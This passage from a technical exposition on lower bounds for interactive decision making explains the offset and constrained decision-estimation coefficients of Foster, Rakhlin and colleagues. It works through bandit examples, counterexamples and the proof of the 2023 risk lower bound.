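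The theorem in the 2021 paper has the same form with larger constants. For every algorithm there is a model in $\mathcal M$ on which

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ \frac T6\ \max_{\gamma>0}\ \sup_{\bar M\in\mathcal M}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\big(\mathcal M^\infty_{\varepsilon}(\bar M),\bar M\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\gamma}{C\,T},$$

where $C=2^{11}\log(\min\{2T,V\})$ and $V$ is the largest likelihood ratio between models in the class (or $e$, if that is larger).

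For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the raised arms stay within the allowed set once $\gamma$ is about 1,120, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.004. The derivation above gives a lower bound of 4.5 on expected regret, the bound tailored to bandits gives 11, and the published constants give only about 0.35. All three bounds have the correct order, $\sqrt{AT}$.

### A weaker restriction and a rare event

The other 2021 theorem, which holds only with low probability, restricts the opponent much less. It uses the set

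$$\mathcal M_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\big\{M\in\mathcal M:\ f^M(\pi_M)\le f^{\bar M}(\pi_{\bar M})+\varepsilon\big\},$$

which excludes only models whose best decision earns more than $\varepsilon$ above the best decision of $\bar M$. All other mean rewards are free. For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and every algorithm, there is a model in $\mathcal M$ on which, with probability at least $\delta/2$,

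$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \ge\ \frac1{6C}\ \max_{\gamma\ge\sqrt{CT}}\ \min\Big\{\Big(\sup_{\bar M\in\mathcal M}\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M_\varepsilon(\bar M),\bar M)-15\,\delta\Big)T,\ \gamma\Big\}.$$

Here $C=2^{15}\log(\min\{2T,V\})$ and again $\varepsilon=\gamma/(CT)$.

The loss of a single decision no longer has a small upper bound, so the proof bounds the total regret instead. Suppose the regret stays below order $\gamma$ except with probability $\delta$. In runs where it does, the average loss per round is at most of order $\gamma/T$, which is as small as $\varepsilon$, and the change of measure works. In the remaining runs the loss can be 1 in every round, which is why a multiple of $\delta$ is subtracted. If the supposition is false, the regret exceeds order $\gamma$ with probability at least $\delta$, which gives the second entry in the minimum.

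As the earlier example with ten arms showed, this theorem gives only a weak lower bound on expected regret. That lower bound is at most $\gamma\delta/2$, and $15\,\delta$ must be smaller than the coefficient, which is at most $A/(4\gamma)$ for $A$ arms. The lower bound therefore stays below $A/120$ for any number of rounds.

The theorem does constrain algorithms whose regret has thin tails. Suppose that, for every $\delta$, an algorithm's regret is at most $R\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the subtraction has little effect in most problems, and $R$ must then be at least the bound divided by a factor of order $\log T$. The uniform restriction on losses makes the change of measure valid for averages over all runs, so the bound also applies to algorithms that incur nearly all their regret in rare runs.

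### Why some restriction is necessary

The bound is false without any localization. Foster and Rakhlin give a counterexample with $A=T^2$ ordinary arms whose rewards have no noise. Under $M_0$, every ordinary arm has reward 1/2, and under $M_i$, arm $i$ has reward 1 and the others have reward 1/2. One extra decision has reward 0 and, with probability $1/\sqrt T$, reveals the index of an arm, which is $i$ under $M_i$ and random under $M_0$.

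With $M_0$ as the reference and $\gamma=T^{3/4}$, the coefficient of the full class is at least of order $T^{-1/4}$, so a bound without localization would put the regret at order $T^{3/4}$. But a learner can play the extra decision until the outcome reveals an arm, then play that arm from then on. This takes $\sqrt T$ rounds on average and the learner loses at most 1 in each, so its expected regret is at most $\sqrt T$. For $T=10^8$, that is 10,000, while $T^{3/4}$ is a million.

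Localization corrects the error. The losses under $M_i$ differ from those under $M_0$ by as much as 1/2, so $M_i$ is in the allowed set only when $\gamma$ is at least $14\,T$. At $\gamma = 14\,T$, the coefficient is of order $1/\sqrt T$ for large $T$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt T$.

### Three gaps

Foster and colleagues returned to these bounds in 2023 and named three places where they fall short of the upper bounds.

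Localization, the restriction that makes the bound hold in expectation, can remove the models that make a problem hard. For example, let $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and let rewards be normal with variance 1. Under $\bar M$, arms 1 and 2 have means 0.501 and 0.500, and under $M$ these means are swapped. A third arm has mean 0.25 under $\bar M$ and 0.26 under $M$. Telling the models apart with the third arm takes on the order of 10,000 plays and a regret of about 2,500, whereas choosing between the first two arms by coin flip loses only 500 over all $T$ rounds. The third arm is therefore of little use, and by the two-armed argument the regret is still at least 74 on one of the models. But the losses on the third arm differ by 0.01 between the models, so $M$ is in the allowed set only if $\gamma$ is at least 280,000. With $\gamma$ that large, a learner that plays arm 1 has a value of at most zero in the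 game, since $0.001-\gamma\cdot0.00000025$ is negative. The bound in expectation is therefore zero.

**Reference models.** The derivation uses the algorithm's regret under $\bar M$, so $\bar M$ has to be a model on which the algorithm is supposed to do well. The upper bounds also use mixtures of models as references, which can give a much larger coefficient. Suppose that one of 1,000 arms gives reward 1, the others give 1/2, and there is no noise. If the good arm is random, any learner tries about 500 wrong arms on average and has regret of about 250. With a reference from the class, the learner in the game plays that model's good arm. Under any other model, this arm gives 1/2 instead of 1, so the squared distance is 2 and the coefficient is zero for $\gamma\ge1/4$. Smaller values of $\gamma$ don't improve the lower bound, because localization then leaves the opponent no other model. If the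 reference is instead the equal mixture of all 1,000 models, each arm gives 1 with probability 0.001. Every model in the class is close to this mixture except at its own good arm, and at $\gamma=50$ the coefficient is at least 0.35.

The 2021 upper bound for a finite model class contains $\gamma\log|\mathcal M|$, while the lower bound contains only $\gamma$. A variant of the upper bound replaces $|\mathcal M|$ with the number of decisions that are optimal under some model. For $A$ arms, the lower bound has the correct order, and the variant is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\log A}$. For linear bandits on the unit ball, the coefficient is of order $d/\gamma$, so the lower bound is only of order $\sqrt{dT}$, while the variant has the correct order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. The constrained coefficient closes the gaps between the bounds due to localization and reference models, but Foster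 and colleagues left the estimation gap open.

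## Bounds in expectation for every algorithm

In the game that defines the offset coefficient, the opponent can pick any model, but its score drops by $\gamma$ for each unit of information that the learner gains. In 2023, Foster and colleagues replaced this penalty with a limit on the opponent's choice, allowing only models that the learner's own decisions would barely distinguish from the reference.

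For a reference model $\bar M$ and a radius $\varepsilon>0$, the constrained decision-estimation coefficient for regret is

$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

with the value zero if no model meets the limit. The learner picks $p$, and the opponent then looks for the model on which $p$ loses most, among those within distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference when the learner plays $p$.

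The useful radius $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. Over $T$ rounds, the squared Hellinger distance between the two histories is at most $7T\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=1/(24\sqrt T)$ this bound is about 0.012, so the two error probabilities of any test between the models sum to at least 0.89. The modulus of continuity uses the same kind of limit on the Hellinger distance, at the same radius.

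### Why the reference model counts as an opponent

The coefficient of a whole class takes the worst reference among all mixtures of its models, a set written $\mathrm{co}(\mathcal M)$, and adds the reference to the opponent's options:

$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M)=\sup_{\bar M\in\mathrm{co}(\mathcal M)}\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon\big(\mathcal M\cup\{\bar M\},\bar M\big).$$

The learner must therefore do reasonably well under $\bar M$ too, even though a mixture need not be a model that the learner can face.

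An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a bandit has a very large number of arms, all with mean 0.50 except one good arm with mean 0.51. An extra decision gives zero reward and reveals one coin flip for every arm. The coins are fair except the good arm's, which lands heads with probability 0.51. The reference is the equal mixture of these models over all choices of the good arm. With so many arms, this mixture is almost the same as a bandit with no good arm and only fair coins.

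Let $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The extra decision separates each model from the reference by a squared distance of about 0.0001, so a learner that plays it in slightly more than 1 percent of rounds pushes every model in the class beyond the limit. The opponent can then pick only the reference, under which the learner loses about 0.005 per round by exploring. If the opponent could not pick the reference, the value would be zero. If the learner explores less, some model with a good arm stays within the limit, and the learner loses about 0.01 per round under that model. The coefficient is therefore at least about 0.005, which corresponds to a regret of 5,000, compared with $\sqrt T=1{,}000$.

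Foster and colleagues prove that for every small radius $\varepsilon$ there is a class whose coefficient is at most of order $\varepsilon$ without the reference and at least of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ with it. When $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, the best possible regret on this class is of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms, which matches the rate given by the coefficient with the reference.

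### Separate distributions for exploring and deciding

For risk, only the final decision counts, so the learner may explore with one distribution $q$ and draw its final decision from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{pdec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p,\,q}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

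This is never larger than the version for regret, because the learner may still choose $q=p$. It is much smaller in the coin example, where the learner can let $q$ play the extra decision in every round. All the models are beyond the limit once $\varepsilon^2$ is below 0.0001, which happens after roughly 10,000 rounds, and the value for that reference is then zero.

The coefficient of the class, $\mathrm{pdec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M)$, is again the largest value over reference models that are mixtures of models in the class, but the reference no longer needs to be included in the class. Including it changes the value by at most $4\varepsilon$, up to a factor of $\sqrt3$ in the radius.

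### The two theorems

Both theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1. With $V$ again the largest likelihood ratio in the class, let

$$\varepsilon_T=\frac{c}{\sqrt{T\,\log\min\{T,V\}}}$$

for a small constant $c$. For risk, Foster and colleagues prove that if $\mathrm{pdec}^{c}_{\varepsilon_T}(\mathcal M)\ge48\sqrt2\,\varepsilon_T$, then for every algorithm there is a model in $\mathcal M$ on which

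$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Risk}(T)]\ \ge\ c_1\,\mathrm{pdec}^{c}_{\varepsilon_T}(\mathcal M).$$

Their proof gives $c_1=3/320$. For regret, if $\mathrm{dec}^{c}_{\varepsilon_T}(\mathcal M)\ge C\varepsilon_T$ for a certain constant $C$, then for every algorithm there is a model in $\mathcal M$ on which

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ \frac{c_2\,\mathrm{dec}^{c}_{\varepsilon_T}(\mathcal M)\,T-C'\sqrt T}{\log T}.$$

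The proofs need these conditions because two models within the limit can differ by about $\varepsilon$ in the mean reward of the learner's decisions, and the proofs cannot separate this difference from a loss of the same size. The theorems are therefore useful only for problems whose regret exceeds a constant times $\sqrt T$.

The regret theorem can lose logarithmic factors in two places. When likelihood ratios are unbounded, the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. Applying the theorem to an equally hard subclass with bounded ratios, such as coins with success probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, usually avoids this. The second loss, a division by $\log T$, comes from the part of the proof that handles reference models outside the class, and it disappears if the reference belongs to the class. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and a coefficient proportional to $\varepsilon$, the two losses together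 weaken the bound by a factor of about 50.

Foster and Rakhlin give a newer version for regret without either logarithm. For every $T\ge1$ and every algorithm, the expected regret on the worst model in the class is at least

$$\frac T8\Big(\mathrm{dec}^{c}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal M)-6\varepsilon-\frac1T\Big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1{24\sqrt T}.$$

Subtracting $6\varepsilon$ replaces the separate condition. With different constants, the bound also holds for normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1.

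### What the new bounds no longer assume

Foster and colleagues describe their lower bounds as holding in expectation, globally, and for all algorithms. Some earlier bounds had only one or two of these properties.

A lower bound in expectation applies to an algorithm's average regret over all runs, which the low-probability theorem of 2021 barely constrains. Bounds that hold with a given probability are still useful for a learner who cares about unlucky runs, and *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) lower-bounds the loss that an algorithm incurs with a given probability.

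A global bound lets the opponent use any model in the class. The 2021 bound in expectation compares losses at every decision. The constrained coefficient instead averages the distance over the learner's own decisions, so a large difference at a decision the learner avoids has little effect.

In the earlier three-armed example, arms 1 and 2 have means 0.501 and 0.500 in one order or the other, and arm 3 has mean 0.25 or 0.26 depending on the order. At a radius of 0.001, the learner would have to play arm 3 in about 3 percent of rounds to exclude the alternative model, and would lose about 0.0076 per round by doing so. It loses only 0.001 by confusing the first two arms. The learner therefore does best by choosing between arms 1 and 2 with a coin flip, so the value is 0.0005, whereas the 2021 bound in expectation was zero. But 0.0005 is smaller than the radius, so the conditions of the new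 theorems fail for such a small problem, and the two-armed argument still gives the better bound.

The limit also implies a form of localization. If $p$ is the learner's best distribution, then every model within the limit has a best mean reward at most $\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ above that of the reference, because a model with a much higher best mean reward would be too easy to detect.

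The 2023 theorems also cover algorithms whose regret varies widely from run to run. A bound from 2022 used the weaker localization and held in expectation, but only for algorithms whose root-mean-square regret is of the same order as their expected regret. An algorithm that has no regret in 99 percent of runs and loses 1 in every round of the others does not meet this condition. Over a million rounds, its expected regret is 10,000 and its root-mean-square regret is 100,000. The ratio grows as the bad runs become rarer.

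### A hundred arms and a million rounds

Let $\mathcal M$ contain all bandits with $A$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1. Let the reference model be the bandit in which every arm has mean 1/2, and let $M_i$ be the same bandit with the mean of arm $i$ raised to $1/2+\Delta$. $M_i$ differs from the reference only at arm $i$, where the squared Hellinger distance is about $\Delta^2$ for small $\Delta$.

Whatever distribution $p$ the learner picks, it plays some arm $i$ with probability at most $1/A$. Under $p$, the average squared distance between $M_i$ and the reference is then at most about $\Delta^2/A$. The opponent can therefore raise that arm by $\Delta=\varepsilon\sqrt A$ and stay within the limit. The learner loses $\Delta$ whenever it plays another arm, so

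$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M)\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1A\Big)\varepsilon\sqrt A\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt A}{2},$$

up to the approximation of the distance.

With $A=100$, $T=1{,}000{,}000$, and all constants set to one, the radius is 0.001, the raised arm has mean 0.51, and the coefficient is about 0.0099. Multiplying the coefficient by $T$ gives a regret of about 9,900, close to $\sqrt{AT}=10{,}000$.

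The proven constants are much worse. In Foster and Rakhlin's version, the radius is 1/24,000, the coefficient is about 0.00041, and the lower bound on regret is only 20, compared with 368 from the argument tailored to bandits with normal rewards. With fewer than about 40 arms, the calculation with Foster and Rakhlin's constants gives no positive bound. The published condition for risk is even stricter. The coefficient of this class is never more than $\varepsilon\sqrt A$, so the condition can hold only with more than 4,600 arms. The general theorems are good for finding the right rate, but a tailored proof is better if the numerical value of the bound matters.

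The reference does not have to belong to the class. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one arm has mean $1/2+\Delta$ and all the others have mean 1/2. The bandit with all means equal to 1/2 is then outside the class. Foster and colleagues note that with references from the class, the offset coefficient is at most $1/\gamma$ for any $\Delta$, so the older lower bounds on regret are of order at most $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 here. With the equal-means bandit as the reference and $\Delta$ of order $\sqrt{A/T}$, the new bound is of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms.

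### Three shapes of the coefficient

The calculation for arms works for any class with a similar family of hard models. Suppose the family is $M_1,\dots,M_N$, where each $M_i$ differs from the reference only at decision $\pi_i$, by a squared distance of at most $\beta^2$, and every other decision loses at least $\alpha$ under $M_i$. For at least one $i$, the learner plays $\pi_i$ with probability at most $1/N$. The expected squared distance between $M_i$ and the reference is then at most $\beta^2/N$, so $M_i$ is within the limit whenever $\varepsilon\ge\beta/\sqrt N$. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that the coefficient is then at least of order $\alpha$.

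In most known problems, the coefficient follows one of three patterns as the radius shrinks. In the table, $C$ is a constant that depends on the problem, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and logarithms are left out.

| Coefficient at radius $\varepsilon$ | Lower bound on regret | Rounds needed for a risk of $\tau$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ | $\sqrt{CT}$ | $C/\tau^2$ | $A$ arms, with $C=A$ |
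| $\varepsilon^{1-\rho}$ | $T^{(1+\rho)/2}$ | $\tau^{-2/(1-\rho)}$ | Lipschitz bandits, with $\rho=d/(d+2)$ |
| constant for $\varepsilon\ge1/\sqrt C$, then zero | $\min\{C,T\}$ | $C$, for small $\tau$ | $A$ arms without noise, with $C$ of order $A$ |

We get the regret column by setting $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$ and multiplying by $T$. For the risk column, we assume that the risk coefficient has the same form.

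Most standard problems follow the first pattern. For finite MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, $C$ is of order $HSA$. For linear bandits it is $d$, which gives $\sqrt{dT}$, while the true rate on the cube is $d\sqrt T$.

For Lipschitz bandits, the hard models each have a bump in one of $m^d$ cells. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are of order $1/m$, so the models stay within the limit when $\varepsilon$ is of order $m^{-(d+2)/2}$. The coefficient is then of order $1/m$, or $\varepsilon^{2/(d+2)}$. For two drugs ($d=2$), the coefficient is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, as in the direct proof.

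In the noiseless case, one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. The squared distance at the good arm is 2, so the opponent can hide this arm when $\varepsilon^2\ge2/A$. The learner then incurs regret of nearly 1 per round until $T$ is of order $A$. For larger $T$, the coefficient at radius $1/\sqrt T$ is zero, but the regret from the first rounds remains, so the lower bound stays at order $A$.

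The same pattern appears with noise if the gap is fixed. For $A$ arms and a gap of $\Delta$, the coefficient is of order $\Delta$ for radii down to $\Delta/\sqrt A$, which gives a regret of order $A/\Delta$. With 100 arms and a gap of 0.1, the learner loses about 0.1 per round for about 10,000 rounds, a total regret of about 1,000.

In some classes $C$ is very large. A ReLU bandit has mean reward $\max\{0,\langle\pi,\theta\rangle-b\}$, a linear function cut off at zero. If the threshold $b$ is high, the mean reward is zero unless $\pi$ points in nearly the same direction as $\theta$. The learner then has to search a number of directions that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$, and trying one gives no information about the others. Foster and colleagues list a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(d)}$ on regret, where $\Omega(d)$ means at least a constant times $d$. Cutting off a linear function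 can therefore raise the sample complexity from polynomial to exponential in $d$.

### A limit and a price

The constrained coefficient is never much larger than the offset one. For any $p$ and $\gamma$, a model within the limit costs the opponent at most $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ in the offset game. Its loss is therefore at most the value of the offset objective plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, and

$$\mathrm{dec}^{c}_\varepsilon(\mathcal M,\bar M)\ \le\ \inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\max\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M),0\}+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

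For $A$ arms the offset coefficient is at most $A/(4\gamma)$. Setting $\gamma=\sqrt A/(2\varepsilon)$ gives an upper bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt A$, which the value computed above matches up to the factor $1-1/A$.

In many optimization problems, replacing a constraint with a suitable penalty gives the same answer. This property, called strong duality, fails here. The earlier counterexample to bounds without localization shows how large the resulting gap is. It has $T^2$ noiseless arms and an extra decision that names one of them with probability $\beta=1/\sqrt T$. Let $T=10^8$, so that $\beta=0.0001$, and take the model without a good arm as the reference, with radius $1/\sqrt T=0.0001$.

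With a limit, the learner needs to play the extra decision in only about 1 round in 20,000. Each play separates the models by a squared distance of about $2\beta$, so these plays put all but a negligible fraction of the models beyond the limit. Spreading the remaining plays evenly over the arms handles the other models. The learner loses about 0.000025 per round under the reference, or 2,500 over all rounds.

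With a penalty on information, the opponent can still pick a model with a good arm. The learner loses about 1/2 on such a model, so the opponent avoids it only when the penalty exceeds that loss. The learner must therefore play the extra decision in about $1/(4\gamma\beta)$ of the rounds, which makes the offset coefficient about $1/(8\gamma\beta)$. Adding $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ and choosing the best fixed $\gamma$, about 350,000, gives 0.007 per round, or 700,000 in total. The limit acts like a $\gamma$ chosen after the opponent has picked its model, with a value of zero for a model within the limit and no upper bound for any other.

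More generally, the constrained coefficient in this example is at most $8\varepsilon^2/\beta$, while the best bound from the offset coefficient is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt\beta$. Foster and Rakhlin show that an algorithm based on the constrained coefficient has regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, whereas the guarantee based on the offset coefficient is of order $T^{3/4}$ for every $\gamma$.

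A weak inequality holds in the other direction. Because no loss exceeds 1, a model at a squared distance above $1/\gamma$ cannot help the opponent in the offset game, so $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\bar M)\le\mathrm{dec}^{c}_{1/\sqrt\gamma}(\mathcal M,\bar M)$. For $A$ arms this gives a bound of only $\sqrt{A/\gamma}$. With 100 arms and a million rounds, the regret guarantee would then be of order $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}\approx46{,}000$ instead of 10,000.

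The constrained and offset coefficients agree again if the offset game is localized tightly enough. Under a regularity condition on how fast the constrained coefficient shrinks, Foster and colleagues show that it equals, up to constants and a term of order $\varepsilon$, the largest offset coefficient over all $\gamma$ above order $1/\varepsilon$. For each $\gamma$, the opponent may use only models whose best reward is at most order $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ above the reference model's. The 2023 regret bound is therefore never weaker than the older ones by more than logarithmic factors and a term of order $\sqrt T$. For risk, the two coefficients give the same rates up to logarithms without localization, as long as the constrained coefficient shrinks no faster than $\varepsilon$.

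## How the bound for every algorithm is proved

Proving the 2023 theorem for risk requires finding, for every algorithm, a model in the class on which its final decision is poor. The bandit proofs did this by raising the mean reward of an arm that the algorithm seldom plays. For a general class, Foster and colleagues treat the algorithm's behaviour as the learner's move in the game that defines the constrained coefficient. The opponent's replies to that move give the hard models.

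### Recording the algorithm's play

Fix an algorithm, a horizon $T$ and a reference model $\bar M$ with rewards between 0 and 1. Run the algorithm under $\bar M$, and let $\bar q$ be the distribution of its decision in a uniformly random round and $\bar p$ the distribution of its final decision.

By the earlier change of measure, the squared Hellinger distance between the histories under $M$ and $\bar M$ is at most $CT\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\bar q}[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))]$. The 2023 proof uses $C=256\log\min\{T,V\}$. Set

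$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{10\sqrt{CT}}.$$

If the average squared distance under $\bar q$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the squared distance between the histories is at most 1/100, and their total variation distance is at most 1/10. The final decision depends only on the history, so the probability that it falls in any given set changes by at most 1/10 between $M$ and $\bar M$.

Let $\delta$ be the risk coefficient $\mathrm{pdec}^c$ of the class for the reference $\bar M$ at the slightly smaller radius $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. The theorem assumes $\delta\ge48\,\varepsilon$. The proof needs models that are close to $\bar M$ under $\bar q$ and also under some distribution $p$ of final decisions. To get them, let the learner in the game explore with the equal mixture of $\bar q$ and $p$. A model within $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ of $\bar M$ under the mixture has an average squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$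 under each of the two. Since no choice by the learner can push the value of the game below $\delta$, every $p$ satisfies

$$\sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p}[g^M]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\bar q}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M,\bar M)\big]\le\varepsilon^2,\ \ \mathbb E_{p}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M,\bar M)\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}\ \ge\ \delta.$$

### Choosing the two models

$M_1$ can be any model in the class that meets both limits with $p=\bar p$. At least one exists, because otherwise the supremum would be zero. $M_1$ does not have to be hard for the algorithm.

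A decision is bad for a model if it loses at least $\delta/16$ under that model, and good otherwise. If the final decision under $\bar M$ is bad for $M_1$ with probability at least 1/2, then it is bad with probability at least 0.4 when $M_1$ is true. The algorithm's risk on $M_1$ is then at least $\delta/40$, and the proof is complete.

If not, let $G$ be the set of decisions that are good for $M_1$, so that $\bar p(G)\ge1/2$. Let $p'$ be the distribution of the final decision under $\bar M$, given that it lies in $G$. Let $M_2$ be the model on which $p'$ has the largest average loss, among those close to $\bar M$ under both $\bar q$ and $p'$. By the inequality above, the average loss of $p'$ under $M_2$ is at least $\delta$.

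The proof cannot simply choose the model on which $\bar p$ itself loses most, because that loss could come from a rare event. Suppose $\delta=0.01$, and that under $\bar M$ the algorithm names a worthless decision in 1 percent of runs, losing 1 each time. With a total variation distance of 1/10, the algorithm may never name this decision when the chosen model is true. If $\bar M$ belonged to the class, these mistakes would count as risk under $\bar M$, but $\bar M$ may lie outside the class, and the algorithm need not perform well there.

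### Why one of the two models is hard

The mean of a reward between 0 and 1 differs between two models by at most the total variation distance between their outcomes, and therefore by at most the Hellinger distance. Both $M_1$ and $M_2$ are close to $\bar M$ on the decisions in $G$. The triangle inequality then bounds their average squared distance from each other, and hence the difference in their mean rewards:

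$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\bar p}\Big[\mathbf 1\{\pi\in G\}\,\big|f^{M_1}(\pi)-f^{M_2}(\pi)\big|\Big]\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{24}.$$

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the best mean rewards under $M_1$ and $M_2$. For every decision $\pi$,

$$v_2-v_1=g^{M_2}(\pi)-g^{M_1}(\pi)+f^{M_2}(\pi)-f^{M_1}(\pi).$$

Decisions in $G$ lose at least $\delta$ on average under $M_2$ and less than $\delta/16$ under $M_1$, while their mean rewards hardly differ between the two models. So $M_2$ must have a better best decision. Averaging the identity over $G$ and using $\bar p(G)\ge1/2$ gives

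$$v_2-v_1\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(\delta-\tfrac{\delta}{16}\big)-2\varepsilon\ \ge\ 0.42\,\delta.$$

Foster and colleagues count a little more loosely and get $\delta/3$, which is enough.

Now consider a decision that is good for both models. By the same identity, it must earn at least $\delta/3-\delta/16=13\delta/48$ more under $M_2$ than under $M_1$. The average difference over $G$ is at most $2\delta/48$, so under $\bar M$ the algorithm names such a decision with probability at most 2/13. The published proof needs only that this probability is at most 1/2. With probability at least 1/2, then, the final decision is bad for $M_1$ or for $M_2$, and for one of them this probability is at least 1/4. When that model is true, the probability is still at least $1/4-1/10=0.15$, so

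$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Risk}(T)]\ \ge\ 0.15\cdot\frac{\delta}{16}=\frac{3\,\delta}{320}.$$

On this model the algorithm ends with a decision at least $\delta/16$ below the best in at least 15 percent of runs, so its expected loss is at least $0.15\cdot\delta/16$. The same steps give an expected loss of at least $19\delta/180$, about 11 times as much, if "bad" means a loss of at least $\delta/3$ and one divides by $\bar p(G)$ when bounding $v_2-v_1$. Chen, Foster and colleagues rederived the theorem in 2024 from a more general inequality.

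### What a limit allows that a penalty did not

The offset game does not force the average squared distance $I$ between $\bar M$ and the opponent's reply to be small. Since losses never exceed 1, we know only that $I\le1/\gamma$ when the coefficient is positive. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and $\gamma=300$, even the sharper change of measure with $C=7$ only bounds the squared distance between the histories by $7\cdot10{,}000/300\approx233$. This bound is useless because that squared distance cannot exceed 2.

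This is why the 2021 theorem on expected regret needed localization.

The constrained coefficient fixes the limit $I\le\varepsilon^2$ before the opponent chooses, so every event has nearly the same probability under $M$ as under $\bar M$, whether a mistake causes a loss of 0.001 or 1. The proof can therefore carry the probability of a bad final decision over from one model to another without restricting the losses. Foster and colleagues note that this works for every algorithm only when the radius $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$.

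### The learner has to see its rewards

The proof can bound differences in mean reward by Hellinger distance only if the learner's data include the reward. A counterexample shows that the theorem is false without this assumption.

Suppose there are 10,000 decisions and one model $M_i$ for each decision $i$. Under $M_i$, decision $i$ earns 0 and all others earn 1, but the learner never sees a reward. Instead, it receives a message with probability $5\cdot10^{-9}$ in each round, whatever it decides. The message is a number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10,000, excluding $i$. Let $T=10^{10}$, and let the reference be the equal mixture of all the models, under which every number is equally likely.

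Each $M_i$ differs from the reference by a squared distance of about $5\cdot10^{-13}$ per round, or 0.005 over all rounds, so the histories are as close as the proof requires with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. In the game, the learner can do no better than name a random decision, so $\delta$ is 0.0001, which is more than $48\,\varepsilon$. The learner's risk is practically zero, because it receives 50 messages on average and any number it receives is an optimal decision. Yet the theorem would put the risk at $9\cdot10^{-7}$ or more.

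The proof fails because $M_1$ and $M_2$ have completely different rewards for decisions 1 and 2, although the data barely distinguish the models. The models also have the same best value, so there is no gap between $v_1$ and $v_2$.

If the rewards lay between 0 and $B$, the error of $2\varepsilon$ would become $2B\varepsilon$. For normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, the difference in means is at most about 2.1 times the Hellinger distance, so the argument still holds with different constants.

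### Why the classical separation condition fails

Two-point proofs in statistics usually rely on a separation condition. In the present notation it requires

$$g^{M_1}(\pi)+g^{M_2}(\pi)\ \ge\ \delta\qquad\text{for every decision }\pi,$$

so that no answer is good for both models. When a statistician estimates a number, this follows from the triangle inequality, because an estimate cannot be close to two numbers that are far apart. The loss of a decision is not a distance and has no such property.

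Suppose all arms have mean 1/2 under $M_1$, and $M_2$ raises arm 7. Arm 7 is then optimal under both models, and the sum is zero. A learner that always named arm 7 would have no risk on either of them. But for that learner the proof would never choose this $M_2$, since raising an arm that the learner names all the time puts the model too far from the reference. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a weaker statement about what the algorithm actually does. With $p_M$ for the distribution of its final decision when $M$ is true, they show that

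$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p_{M_1}}\big[g^{M_1}(\pi)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p_{M_2}}\big[g^{M_2}(\pi)\big]$$

is at least of order $\delta$.

### A midpoint outside the class

The proof uses the reference $\bar M$ only to compare $M_1$ with $M_2$. The distributions of the history under $M_1$ and $M_2$ are each within 1/10 of the distribution under $\bar M$, so they are within 1/5 of each other. The argument does not depend on how well the algorithm performs under $\bar M$, so $\bar M$ need not belong to the class.

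This freedom makes an arbitrarily large difference for the earlier class from the 2021 paper, in which exactly one of $A$ arms has mean $1/2+\Delta$ and the others have mean $1/2$. When the reference is in the class, the learner can play the reference's good arm. If $\Delta$ is clearly larger than $\varepsilon$, playing this arm puts all other models beyond the limit, and the coefficient is zero. If $\Delta$ is smaller, the learner loses at most $\Delta$. So the coefficient is at most of order $\varepsilon$, however many arms there are.

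When the reference is the equal-means bandit and $\Delta=\varepsilon\sqrt A$, the coefficient is again of order $\varepsilon\sqrt A$. The ratio of the two values is of order $\sqrt A$, so it grows without limit as $A$ increases.

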